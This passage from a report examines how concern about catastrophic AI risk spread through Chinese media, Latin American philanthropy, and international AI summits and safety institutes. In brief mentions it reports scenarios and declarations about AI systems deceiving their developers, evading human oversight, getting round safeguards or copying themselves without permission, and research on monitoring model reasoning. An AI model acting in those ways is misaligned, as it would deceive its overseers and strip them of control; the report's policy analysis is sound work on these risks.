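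The readers were mostly people interested in technology and finance. AI Era and Synced, WeChat accounts with millions of followers, carried the best summaries, and large financial outlets covered all four essays. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, threads about *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views and those about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. State-affiliated institutions showed little interest, though The Paper, a state media outlet, picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Some of the attention had little to do with safety. *Situational Awareness* had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well.

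Duff classed 85% of the sources (about 52 of the 61) as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. He describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is a stronger claim than the figure supports. A journalist who summarises a forecast without comment may find it frightening or silly, or may just need a story to publish. Some readers did take it seriously. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels have already left the cliff. Others on Zhihu called *AI 2027* half science fiction, or complained that it was hostile to China.

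The Chinese versions largely left out that hostility. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, yet only 43% of the sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*. Given those percentages, roughly half the articles about the two less popular essays must have mentioned it.

Some translations and summaries softened or removed references to China and its government. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, to "large state entities". A summary of Amodei's essay warned in general terms about misuse of AI to seize power, where Amodei had written explicitly about the Chinese government. AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027* left out China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted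 the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat.

Duff thinks individual writers and editors made these choices, since the originals are freely accessible in mainland China and some sources did discuss China openly. He considers self-censorship the most likely motive, but adds that the audience may just find new technology more interesting than geopolitics.

By Acharya's standard, Amodei's essay kept its core, because readers of the Wall Street News version still read about the dangers of powerful AI and of authoritarian misuse. *AI 2027* lost more. In it, the race with China is why developers press on despite signs that their systems are deceiving them. With China removed, readers learn that AI may take over but not why sensible people would keep building it.

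Duff concludes more broadly that this coverage makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced systems without knowing about the risk of losing control of them. He draws on Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI regulation, who found that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers absorb foreign debates and bring them into rulemaking. The essays could plausibly have influence this way, but Duff does not trace any rule or company decision to one of the four. His sample also consists of online items about these essays, so it can't show how much attention the subject gets compared with other AI topics in Chinese media, or what officials who don't read AI Era have heard.

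The study weakens the version of the carrier account in which foreigners bring the message. Chinese editors sought out the essays because their readers wanted them, and kept the parts they could use. Nobody in Oxford or San Francisco commissioned these summaries.

### Readers who already know English

Translation may matter little if the people who go on to work in the field read the originals anyway. Todd's Chinese respondent expected the first recruits to be elite students and urban professionals who would have no problem with English. Most of the core Czech group could also read English. In Brazil, one translator reported in 2022 that most local supporters he knew had found the ideas in the original sources, often while studying abroad. Lao Mein was more critical in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, finding that expatriates and people outside China filled the Chinese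 forums on the subject, mostly posting in English and repeating Western concepts.

This evidence has a selection problem. The field's jobs, conferences and forums operated in English, so the people who entered it were bound to read English. Asking them how they got there reveals nothing about a Korean engineer or a Brazilian civil servant who might have taken an interest but never had the chance. Rose and Waldmann conceded the practical point that readers of a translation might struggle to turn their interest into work, because the jobs and events were elsewhere.

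Translations can also matter to people who can read the original. The same Brazilian translator pointed out that readers who could read Steven Pinker or Yuval Noah Harari in English had often heard of them only because a local edition had come out and their friends were discussing it. Officials and journalists probably hear of authors in the same way. The publication of a Chinese *Human Compatible* gave Huang and Zhang an occasion to recommend Russell to Chinese readers, though they presumably did not need the translation to understand him.

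Translations probably did little to recruit researchers, at least in the early years. Evidence from China suggests they did more to reach the press, senior scientists and a wider technical public, but that is only one country, and its technology press is unusually large.

In August 2022 a commenter, Javier Prieto, suggested that Open Philanthropy choose some languages at random, delay grants for those languages by a year or two and compare the results. Rose replied that the drawbacks of waiting were too great, and that there were too few languages and too many other differences between them for the comparison to mean much.

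## Can foreign philanthropy build institutions that last?

A research institute needs funding for longer than a translation does, because it has to pay salaries every month and convince senior people who could work elsewhere that it will still exist in five years. In Latin America, foreign foundations have supplied most of the money for work on catastrophic AI risk, and two of the region's best-known programmes have already closed. This makes the region a useful test of the carrier account, which predicts that groups shrink when outside money leaves unless a local patron takes them over.

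### Who pays, and where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a July 2026 survey of grant-makers. *Coefficient Giving*, a page published by the research training programme MATS, reports that the funder's technical AI safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. This money is hard to divide by region because recipients may spend it in other countries. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs courses on AI safety, and BlueDot uses part of the grant to pay for courses in Buenos Aires.

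The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34.33 million in grants. The ILINA Program in Kenya was to receive $369,000 and the Singapore AI Safety Hub $336,000, together about 2% of the total. Another 2% was for SaferAI in France and the Simon Institute in Geneva. No recipient on the list is recognisably Latin American, Chinese or Japanese. The Oxford China Policy Lab was to receive $719,000, slightly more than the Kenyan and Singaporean groups combined.

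The count is rough because many groups receive their money through an American charity. ILINA's grant, for example, goes to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. This lets a small group take foreign money without first setting up its own accounts and legal department, but the group may still have neither when the grant ends.

The Long-Term Future Fund gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals and new projects, so it could support a student in São Paulo who belongs to no organisation. It has historically given about $6 million a year. The *Bulletin* notes that the fund was looking for new leadership in April 2026 and has posted no grant updates since early 2024, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its recent grants went to each region.

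### The FTX collapse

For most of 2022, money for experiments was easy to get. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched a charitable Future Fund that February and committed more than $100 million within months. Other funders were generous too, and some would pay for a project in a new country just to learn whether anyone would turn up.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that they probably could not honour many of the grants they had promised. In Latin America, the collapse ended outreach that effective altruism groups had planned.

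The damage spread beyond FTX's own grantees. An organiser of Condor Camp, a Brazilian programme for students, wrote in 2023 that all the grant-makers had become slower and warier for a time, and guessed that experimental projects, including many in poorer countries, had suffered most. Some people had already left by the time money arrived, because young Brazilians or Indians who help to pay their family's bills can't wait half a year for a decision.

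The field's reputation also suffered. The same organiser had heard of professors in Brazil, India and Mexico warning students that AI safety work was unrigorous and resembled a doomsday cult. These were anecdotes, but the problem is plausible. A student in Oxford could meet people in the field and judge them in person, whereas students in countries where nobody worked in it had mainly the news to go on.

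The mood improved in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT and a series of public warnings made concern about catastrophic AI respectable. Open Philanthropy had resumed its grants by then, but organisers found that funders expected more of new projects than before.

### Four programmes in Latin America

Open Philanthropy supported all four of the region's main programmes, in very different amounts.

| Programme | Known grants from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | Main work | Position in 2026 |
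|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, Brazil | $953,662 | Residential camps for students | Closed |
| AI Futures Fellowship, Mexico City | $390,155 | Eight-week research fellowship | Closed |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | $322,510 | Reports and policy advice in Spanish | Active |
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | $12,500, plus support for a research fellowship | Courses, events and research | Active, run mostly by volunteers |

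A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's AI safety groups in 2026 estimated that the funder had given them roughly $800,000. That was too low, because Condor Camp alone received more than that in two grants. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* records $301,197 in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* records another $652,465. Including the Mexican fellowship, the total is $1.34 million, which is still less than 1% of what the funder's technical team gave in 2025.

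Condor Camp ran camps where Brazilian university students discussed existential risk, and later focused on AI. FGV, a leading Brazilian university, names seven of its students who attended one edition and two earlier participants who returned to help run it. In a 2024 funding application, Condor Camp reported that 4% of its participants held AI safety positions, 23% had done some safety research and 25% were working on community building, which includes recruiting others.

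In the latest Brazilian cohort, 82% thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without the camp, but they were guessing, and their hosts had asked the question. The organiser who described the FTX period had worried that the most talented students might find opportunities abroad anyway. A better sign is that two participants wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, and started a class on it at FGV in Rio de Janeiro. The class can continue without the camp if someone is willing to teach it.

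The application was for a camp in South Africa, held in November 2024. It had 24 participants and cost $61,004, or about $2,500 per participant. Some participants founded AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. During the camp, the number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to eight, but the number who worried about funding rose from five to ten. Presumably they had learned what the work involved and how few local funders there were for it.

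Condor Camp has since closed, though it had no obvious shortage of money. Its second grant was more than twice the first, and the South African camp came in under budget. One team member left in 2024 to pursue other projects, and a couple of departures can force an organisation with so few staff to close.

The AI Futures Fellowship was more clearly temporary. Open Philanthropy gave Angela Aristizábal $390,155 to run it at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university. Fellows were to spend January and February 2024 there, each working on a project with a mentor, while other researchers visited. ITAM was a respectable host, but hosting visitors for eight weeks did not commit it to hiring anyone. The programme has since wound down, most likely because nobody paid to repeat it.

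Interest in AI safety continued in Mexico after the fellowship ended. AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* describes simultaneous events in Mérida and Guadalajara in 2026. They were part of a competition that Apart Research, an international AI safety organisation, ran at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that 33 people attended the Colombian event, held in a rented house. Weekend events like these are a good way to find people, but they don't provide jobs afterwards.

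The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which is based in Spain and also works on Latin America, came closest to a conventional institute. ORCG says it started in February 2023. Within months, *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales needs funding* explained that the group's main fundraising had failed and that it would have to pause operations at the end of September unless it raised $87,000 to last until March 2024. Private donors gave $95,000.

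By its own account, ORCG had a productive 2024. Its staff took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published papers on AI regulation and risk, and persuaded Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, to write a foreword to their report on catastrophic risks in Latin America. The group was also invited to contribute to Argentina's national risk management plan for 2024 to 2030, though on a sudden loss of sunlight, as after a nuclear war, rather than on AI.

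The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, or BAISH, started in 2024 and has become the largest AI safety community in the region. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, a 2026 funding appeal, reports more than 250 people in its WhatsApp group and monthly events that draw 50 to 80 people. Its fellowship supported six researchers in the second half of 2025 and has 15 places in the next round. Members have written papers on AI debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a person to judge, and on whether a model's written reasoning can be relied on to monitor it. Much of this work began in weekend competitions.

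Sixteen volunteers run BAISH, the hub in Buenos Aires. It lists $60,500 in grants from four funders but says it is contractually barred from spending the money on salaries. The directors' own donations pay for a part-time operations manager and some community managers. In its appeal, the hub asks for $27,000, enough to fund one and a half posts for six months at $3,000 a month per post. The Mexican fellowship cost 14 times as much. With hindsight, a funder that wanted a lasting organisation would have done better to spend the fellowship money on several years of salaries in Buenos Aires, although BAISH did not yet exist when Open Philanthropy had to choose.

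### Why China could not follow the same route

A Chinese Condor Camp would have faced restrictions under China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, which took effect in January 2017 and put the police in charge of supervising them. To operate legally in mainland China, a foreign non-profit must either register an office, which first requires an approved Chinese body to supervise it, or carry out a temporary activity of up to a year with a Chinese partner, which has to file the plan with the authorities. A foundation that has done neither may not pay people or organisations in mainland China to carry out activities for it, and they may not accept its money. Exchanges between universities, and between scientific institutes, fall under separate rules, so it is easier to arrange a joint workshop than to pay someone's salary.

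A Chinese institution that supervises or partners with a foreign organization has to be willing to answer to the police for whatever that organization does. Few would take that risk for a student camp on the risk of human extinction.

American rules may add to the difficulty. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round as open to organisations worldwide "excluding adversarial nations". This summary is second-hand and does not name the nations.

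Much of the foreign money for work on China has gone to people outside the country. The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* covers five years of tuition and, at American, British and Canadian universities, a stipend of $40,000 a year. Its five fellows are at King's College London, Johns Hopkins, the University of Southern Denmark, Cambridge and Oxford, and the institute has paused new fellowships for autumn 2026. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant provides $450,000 over two years for dialogues between leading scientists from around the world. Packard, a Californian foundation, is not one of the usual AI safety funders. Neither the fellowships nor the grant pays for a permanent post in Beijing or Shanghai.

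Because of China's restrictions on foreign funding, a Chinese group needed a Chinese patron or its own money from the start. One alignment team was living on its founder's savings in 2023. Groups in Brazil and Mexico could put off looking for a local patron while the American grants lasted. The restrictions probably meant that fewer Chinese groups started, but those that did had less to lose when a foreign funder changed its mind.

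### Whose agenda?

Critics object that a group funded from San Francisco will look like a branch of someone else's organisation. This is a practical problem as well as a matter of pride. A ministry in Brasília may reasonably wonder whether the group's advice on AI reflects Brazil's interests or the funder's, and a university that fears being asked the same question will hesitate to create a post. Foreign money can therefore deter the local institutions that would have to take over the funding.

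The usual reply, that no local funder was offering money, is largely true. The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico pay for AI research but have no identifiable programme for AI safety. Without foreign grants, the camps would probably not have taken place.

But the region did have money for AI. The development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business backed LatamGPT, a language model that a Chilean centre coordinates and trains on Latin American texts. The project's main aims are sovereignty and representation. Latin Americans may have considered catastrophic risk and preferred to spend on something else, as the bad-fit account would suggest, but it is at least as likely that research councils do not set up funding for a field in which the country has no professors.

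A better test of the objection is whether funders changed what a group worked on. The Observatorio began with two priorities, AI regulation and food supply after a loss of sunlight. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* records $110,000 for AI policy in the European Union and Latin America, and Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* records another $212,510 for a website on AI risk scenarios. Longview Philanthropy paid for the work on the European code. Meanwhile, the Observatorio had to make an emergency appeal for $55,000 within a month to save all its work outside AI, including the food work that had earned it a hearing in Argentina. The Observatorio had itself chosen to work on AI, but its funders' decisions made that work secure and left the food work, which a Latin American government had asked for, insecure.

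### Telling a lasting institution from a funded project

Funders and local critics can look at the same results and disagree about whether a programme worked. BAISH says it played a key part in placing five members in full-time AI safety jobs, at organisations such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, and helped another 20 into external fellowships and training. For a funder that wants to reduce the global risk, an Argentinian who does good research in London is a success. One commenter on the 2026 map of the region, who had looked at the choices facing early-career people in Chile, argued that most of the strongest opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain or the EU, and that the local projects people prefer generally lack a strong case for their impact. But anyone who leaves might have run something in Buenos Aires, and their departure does not help local institutions take up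 the issue unless they return or keep working with people at home.

The first thing to look for in a local institution is paid staff, some of them senior, who don't have to fit the work around another job. The Observatorio has had such staff, while BAISH has mostly volunteers. Participant numbers are a poor substitute, because a free course can attract plenty of people anywhere. The field can also lose people it has persuaded. The Condor organiser had met people from poorer countries who accepted the arguments about AI risk, went abroad to train, and ended up helping to make AI systems more capable.

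An institution's output counts for more when people outside its network ask for it or use it than when only the funder and other grantees read it. Argentina's request to the Observatorio is one example, and a regulator's use of a BAISH paper would be another.

The hardest test for an institution is surviving after a grant ends, which should mean that someone else now pays for it. By this measure, foreign philanthropy has not yet built a lasting institution for AI safety in Latin America. Condor Camp and the Mexican fellowship no longer exist. The Observatorio survived one failed fundraising round, but private donors rescued it and its AI money still comes from abroad. BAISH's volunteers are evidence of local conviction, which counts against the harshest version of the bad-fit account, though volunteers graduate, have children and move away. All four programmes are also very young, and most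 of the grants lasted only a year or two, so the record is better evidence about short grants than about what long-term funding could do.

Money alone would not ensure that an institution lasts, since the Future of Humanity Institute closed despite generous grants from the same funder. ITAM and the University of Buenos Aires may matter more to the field's future in their countries than any foundation, because a university can employ a lecturer for thirty years. So far the foundations have paid for courses, camps and fellowships around such universities, but for hardly any permanent posts inside them.

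## Did summits and safety institutes spread the concern or dilute it?

Governments can fund an institute year after year, which foreign foundations did not do in Latin America, and they have more power over AI companies. Since 2023 they have met at a series of AI summits, and several have founded safety institutes. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on catastrophic risk. The number of countries signing the summit declarations then grew from 28 to more than 80, while mentions of catastrophe disappeared from the text. The summits may have carried the concern to governments that would otherwise have ignored it, or the hosts may have gained the additional signatures by leaving it out.

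### Four summits and five texts

The governments at Seoul signed two texts, one for leaders and one for ministers. The EU joined all five texts in the table.

| Text | Countries | Extreme harm | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | "Severe risks" | Systems that "evade human oversight" |
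| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | Absent | Absent |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 | Absent | Absent |

Britain made the risks of frontier AI the main subject at Bletchley. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories traced these risks to deliberate misuse and to systems that depart from human intent, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. One reason they gave was that nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do, so their abilities are hard to predict.

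But this is only part of the declaration. The same governments also endorsed fairness, privacy, help for developing countries and a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and some may have signed mainly for those reasons. Much of what dominated the later summits was already in this first declaration.

Britain's most disputed decision was to invite China to the summit. Singer and colleagues describe the invitation as a strategic calculation that Britain stuck to despite considerable controversy. The immediate result was that China signed a declaration that mentions both catastrophe and control. Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes at the summit, which encouraged some Chinese experts to seek a counterpart at home. British ministers told Parliament that the summit had also led to plans for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, to be led by Yoshua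 Bengio.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces what the participants signed. Leaders of ten rich countries called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". A day later, ministers from a much larger group agreed on the summit series' most detailed passage about loss of control. They recognised that severe risks could come from a system able or inclined to escape oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

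The ministers also planned to work with companies and scientists to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China signed neither Seoul text. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, and Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

The hosts changed the event's name as well as its content. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit", and India an "AI Impact Summit". In the Paris statement, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. However, the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", and they did not mention the thresholds. The new ventures they welcomed included a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network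 to study its effects on jobs.

China and India signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused, as Business Standard (2025) reported. Donald Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," so the American refusal was hardly a protest against the statement's missing safety language.

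Many Chinese participants also felt that the emphasis had moved from safety to development, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended side events in Paris. Some expected the safety debate to cool until scientists had stronger evidence that existential risks were close or had already begun to appear.

A year later, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) did not contain the word "safety". The signatories, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, recognised the importance of "security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry, and devoted most of the text to access, skills, growth and energy. The closest they came to a safety measure was the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding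 steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Safety is back on the agenda, but safe use is a narrower aim than safe development, because a system can escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company has used it. The Swiss minister responsible, Albert Rösti, has named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

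### What companies promised in Seoul

The most specific commitments at any of the summits came from companies. On the first day in Seoul, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 of them to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models, according to the British government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company considered severe risks intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

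The companies had committed to giving up a product, which would be expensive, if a stated condition was met. No government signed anything as definite. But the companies set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitment. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

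At the earlier Bletchley summit, four leading developers had voluntarily agreed to let governments test models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The Seoul pledge spread the idea of risk thresholds beyond the American laboratories. Seven of the first 16 signatories were headquartered outside the United States: two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada, China and France. The Chinese company, Zhipu, signed even though its government did not sign the ministers' statement. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, argued that thresholds should be "interoperable" across companies and countries. Otherwise, a model that one company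 considers too dangerous to release could be acceptable to another.

Signing did not mean everyone had the same danger in mind. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, used the occasion to praise Britain and the industry for focusing on "the most pressing concerns", which he listed as misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. Only the last has much to do with keeping control of AI, and someone who gives little thought to catastrophe could sign because of the others.

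The British government added more names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Geopolitechs identifies them as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, the American chip-maker Nvidia and the San Francisco start-up Magic. The organisers did not announce the additions, whereas the first signatures, in Seoul, had been headline news, with quotations from more than 20 executives and experts. The pledge was still gaining signatories, including Chinese ones, but the organisers no longer seemed keen to advertise it.

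### How the safety institute became a form to copy

Britain built its institute out of the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce and gave it a clear technical job. For example, it would test whether a language model helped novices launch cyberattacks. The British and American institutes also work on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. To do this work, an institute needs specialists who could earn far more at AI companies, and it needs those companies to cooperate.

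The Seoul leaders made safety institutes easier to copy. They supported efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions", and proposed an international network in which these bodies would share tests and information about models. A government could therefore qualify by renaming organisations it already had, and could expect to join technical discussions in return. This resembles the imitation under uncertainty that DiMaggio and Powell described.

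Canada, France and India took the cheaper course of dividing the task among existing organisations. Singer and colleagues judge that the original focus on catastrophic risk had diminished by the time ten jurisdictions had institutes. Their evidence is that the French and Indian announcements do not mention control. Two announcements are a small sample, and an institute can change its programme after it has hired people, but the institutes do differ widely in what they were set up to do.

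| Jurisdiction | Set-up | Resources and testing | Catastrophe or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | New government body | £50 million a year and over 100 staff; tests models with developers' consent | Studies how to show that catastrophic harm is unlikely |
| United States | New government body | Testing agreements with five developers | Has done similar work on catastrophic harm |
| EU | Office of the European Commission | Supported by binding duties on developers | The law speaks of "systemic risk" |
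| Singapore | Government-backed institute | Singapore has tested models with a Beijing academy | Names loss of control as a research priority |
| China | Association of existing bodies | No visible staff or budget in mid-2025; some members test models | Launch document names catastrophic and existential risk |
| France | Group of existing bodies | Members share the mandate | Control absent from the launch announcement |
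| India | Group of existing bodies | Members share the mandate | Control absent from the launch announcement |

China's association is unusual because its stated concern is closer to that of the early institutes, while its structure is closer to that of the later ones. Its launch document alone would appear to place it among the more worried institutes in the world, but its staff and budget would barely qualify it as an institute.

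The institutes' names are an even poorer guide to whether concern was diluted. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute about a year after it was founded, and in June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American centre has since gained more access to models. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Trump administration thus arranged more testing than its predecessor had, even after dropping "safety" from the centre's name.

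The centre's future role is less certain. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives the centre's parent agency only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not mention testing directly, and that nobody has explained whether the centre will use this access in its evaluations.

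### The network that took "safety" out of its name

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. In *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the members called themselves technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". They came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. All except Kenya had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

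India and China were not members of the network. Britain had accepted a political row to bring China to its 2023 summit, but a year later the closest technical cooperation to come out of that summit did not include China. Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network as a Western attempt to set the standards for testing AI without China. Some Chinese experts feared that this would push their country into building a rival system.

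The Seoul leaders had hoped that institutes would create evaluations together. The American and British institutes were the first to work together this way on frontier models, and by February 2025 they had jointly tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such tests are hard to extend to all ten members because a developer has to trust every one of them with an unreleased product, so it is easier for members to share a testing method than access to a model.

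The network has moved in that direction. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. Britain took over as coordinator, and its government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities.

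The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes discussions about how to evaluate AI agents and reports that the network completed its first guidance on best practice 20 months after launching. The British institute now justifies the work by saying that "trust in AI and adoption" depend on understanding how systems behave.

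Better measurement could serve the original purpose. Nobody can tell whether a model is inclined to evade oversight without a reliable test, and the test is just as useful if its designers call it measurement science. But the network's public description no longer includes the purpose of the test. Members can agree on how to measure deception without agreeing on how much of it should stop a company from releasing a model, the question the Seoul ministers had promised to answer.

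### The scientific report kept the original question

The study that Britain announced at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Ministers at the Seoul summit welcomed an interim version in 2024. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments nominate members of the report's advisory panel, but researchers write the text.

The summit declarations changed with each host, while loss of control has remained one of the assessment's main subjects. The 2026 edition had a foreword by India's technology minister and came out in the same month that the Indian government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration left out catastrophic risk.

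The assessment could probably do both because it commits governments to so little. A minister who signs a declaration on loss of control may later have to explain what the government has done about it, but a foreword creates no such obligation. Researchers can also report disagreements between experts, whereas diplomats usually remove a sentence they cannot agree on.

The report has also kept a connection with China that the network of institutes lacks. Zeng Yi served on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI helped to write it. All three already took the risk seriously, so their participation is better evidence of a working connection with China than of concern spreading to new people.

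In July 2026 the concern reached an even larger audience through a similar body at the United Nations, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel, and they presented its first report in Geneva at a meeting open to all 193 member states. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

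Tanner and colleagues organised a discussion afterwards, and its participants saw the two scientific reports converging on many of the same risks and on gaps in how developers measure and reduce risk before release. This agreement is encouraging but not fully independent, since Bengio leads both efforts. A member of the old network has brought its central question to the UN, much as the carrier account would predict.

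### More countries, or less substance?

The record does not fit well with the idea that newcomers diluted the declarations. If they had, small groups of committed countries should have used stronger language than large ones. But in Seoul, ten leaders did not mention catastrophe or control, while 27 ministers included severe risks and systems that escape oversight. The network of institutes removed "safety" from its name without admitting any new members. And 26 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, are on the New Delhi list, so most of the original signatories accepted the weaker text themselves.

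The hosts' priorities and American politics explain the shift in focus better than the size of the summits does. Britain organised its summit around frontier risks, France around open models and public benefit, and India around access. The United States co-founded the first safety institutes under Biden, then under Trump sent Vance to Paris, where he mocked worries about safety. Size may still have mattered, because a host who needs 87 signatures has a reason to avoid awkward subjects such as catastrophic risk. But the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration even though it left that subject out.

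The case that summits spread concern depends on what governments did at home afterwards. Singapore and India both signed the statements issued at Bletchley and at the ministers' meeting in Seoul. Singapore's institute now treats loss of control as a research priority. India announced its institute without mentioning loss of control, then hosted a summit that did not address it. Attending the same meetings for two years evidently did not make the two governments equally concerned, and Singapore might have taken up the issue without any summit.

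Many governments also came for help in using AI. The organisers of the 2026 UN meeting received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computers and institutions needed to use AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. The two aims overlap, because a country without engineers cannot test a model or judge anyone else's test. Still, the ranking suggests that widening the summits brought in governments whose first priority was obtaining the technology.

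The declarations therefore did dilute the concern, but the summits' overall record is better than that suggests. Bletchley and Seoul produced institutes that test models, a scientific assessment that has continued through two changes of host, and a corporate pledge that Chinese companies later joined. All of these began between November 2023 and May 2024, when the host wanted to talk about catastrophe and the US government agreed, while the later summits mostly brought in a larger audience.

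The Geneva summit will show whether the larger audience can agree on any of the original concerns about catastrophic AI. Switzerland could reuse the wording on systems that evade human oversight from the 2024 statement, which its minister signed.

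## China to 2025: conviction or a seat at the table?

Chinese scientists wrote about machines that might escape human control years before governments held summits on the subject. When Chinese officials joined those summits, foreign observers disagreed about whether China shared the fear or only wanted to stop other countries from writing the rules without it. The answer depends partly on who in China raised the concern first and where they had found the idea.

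### What the early authors had read

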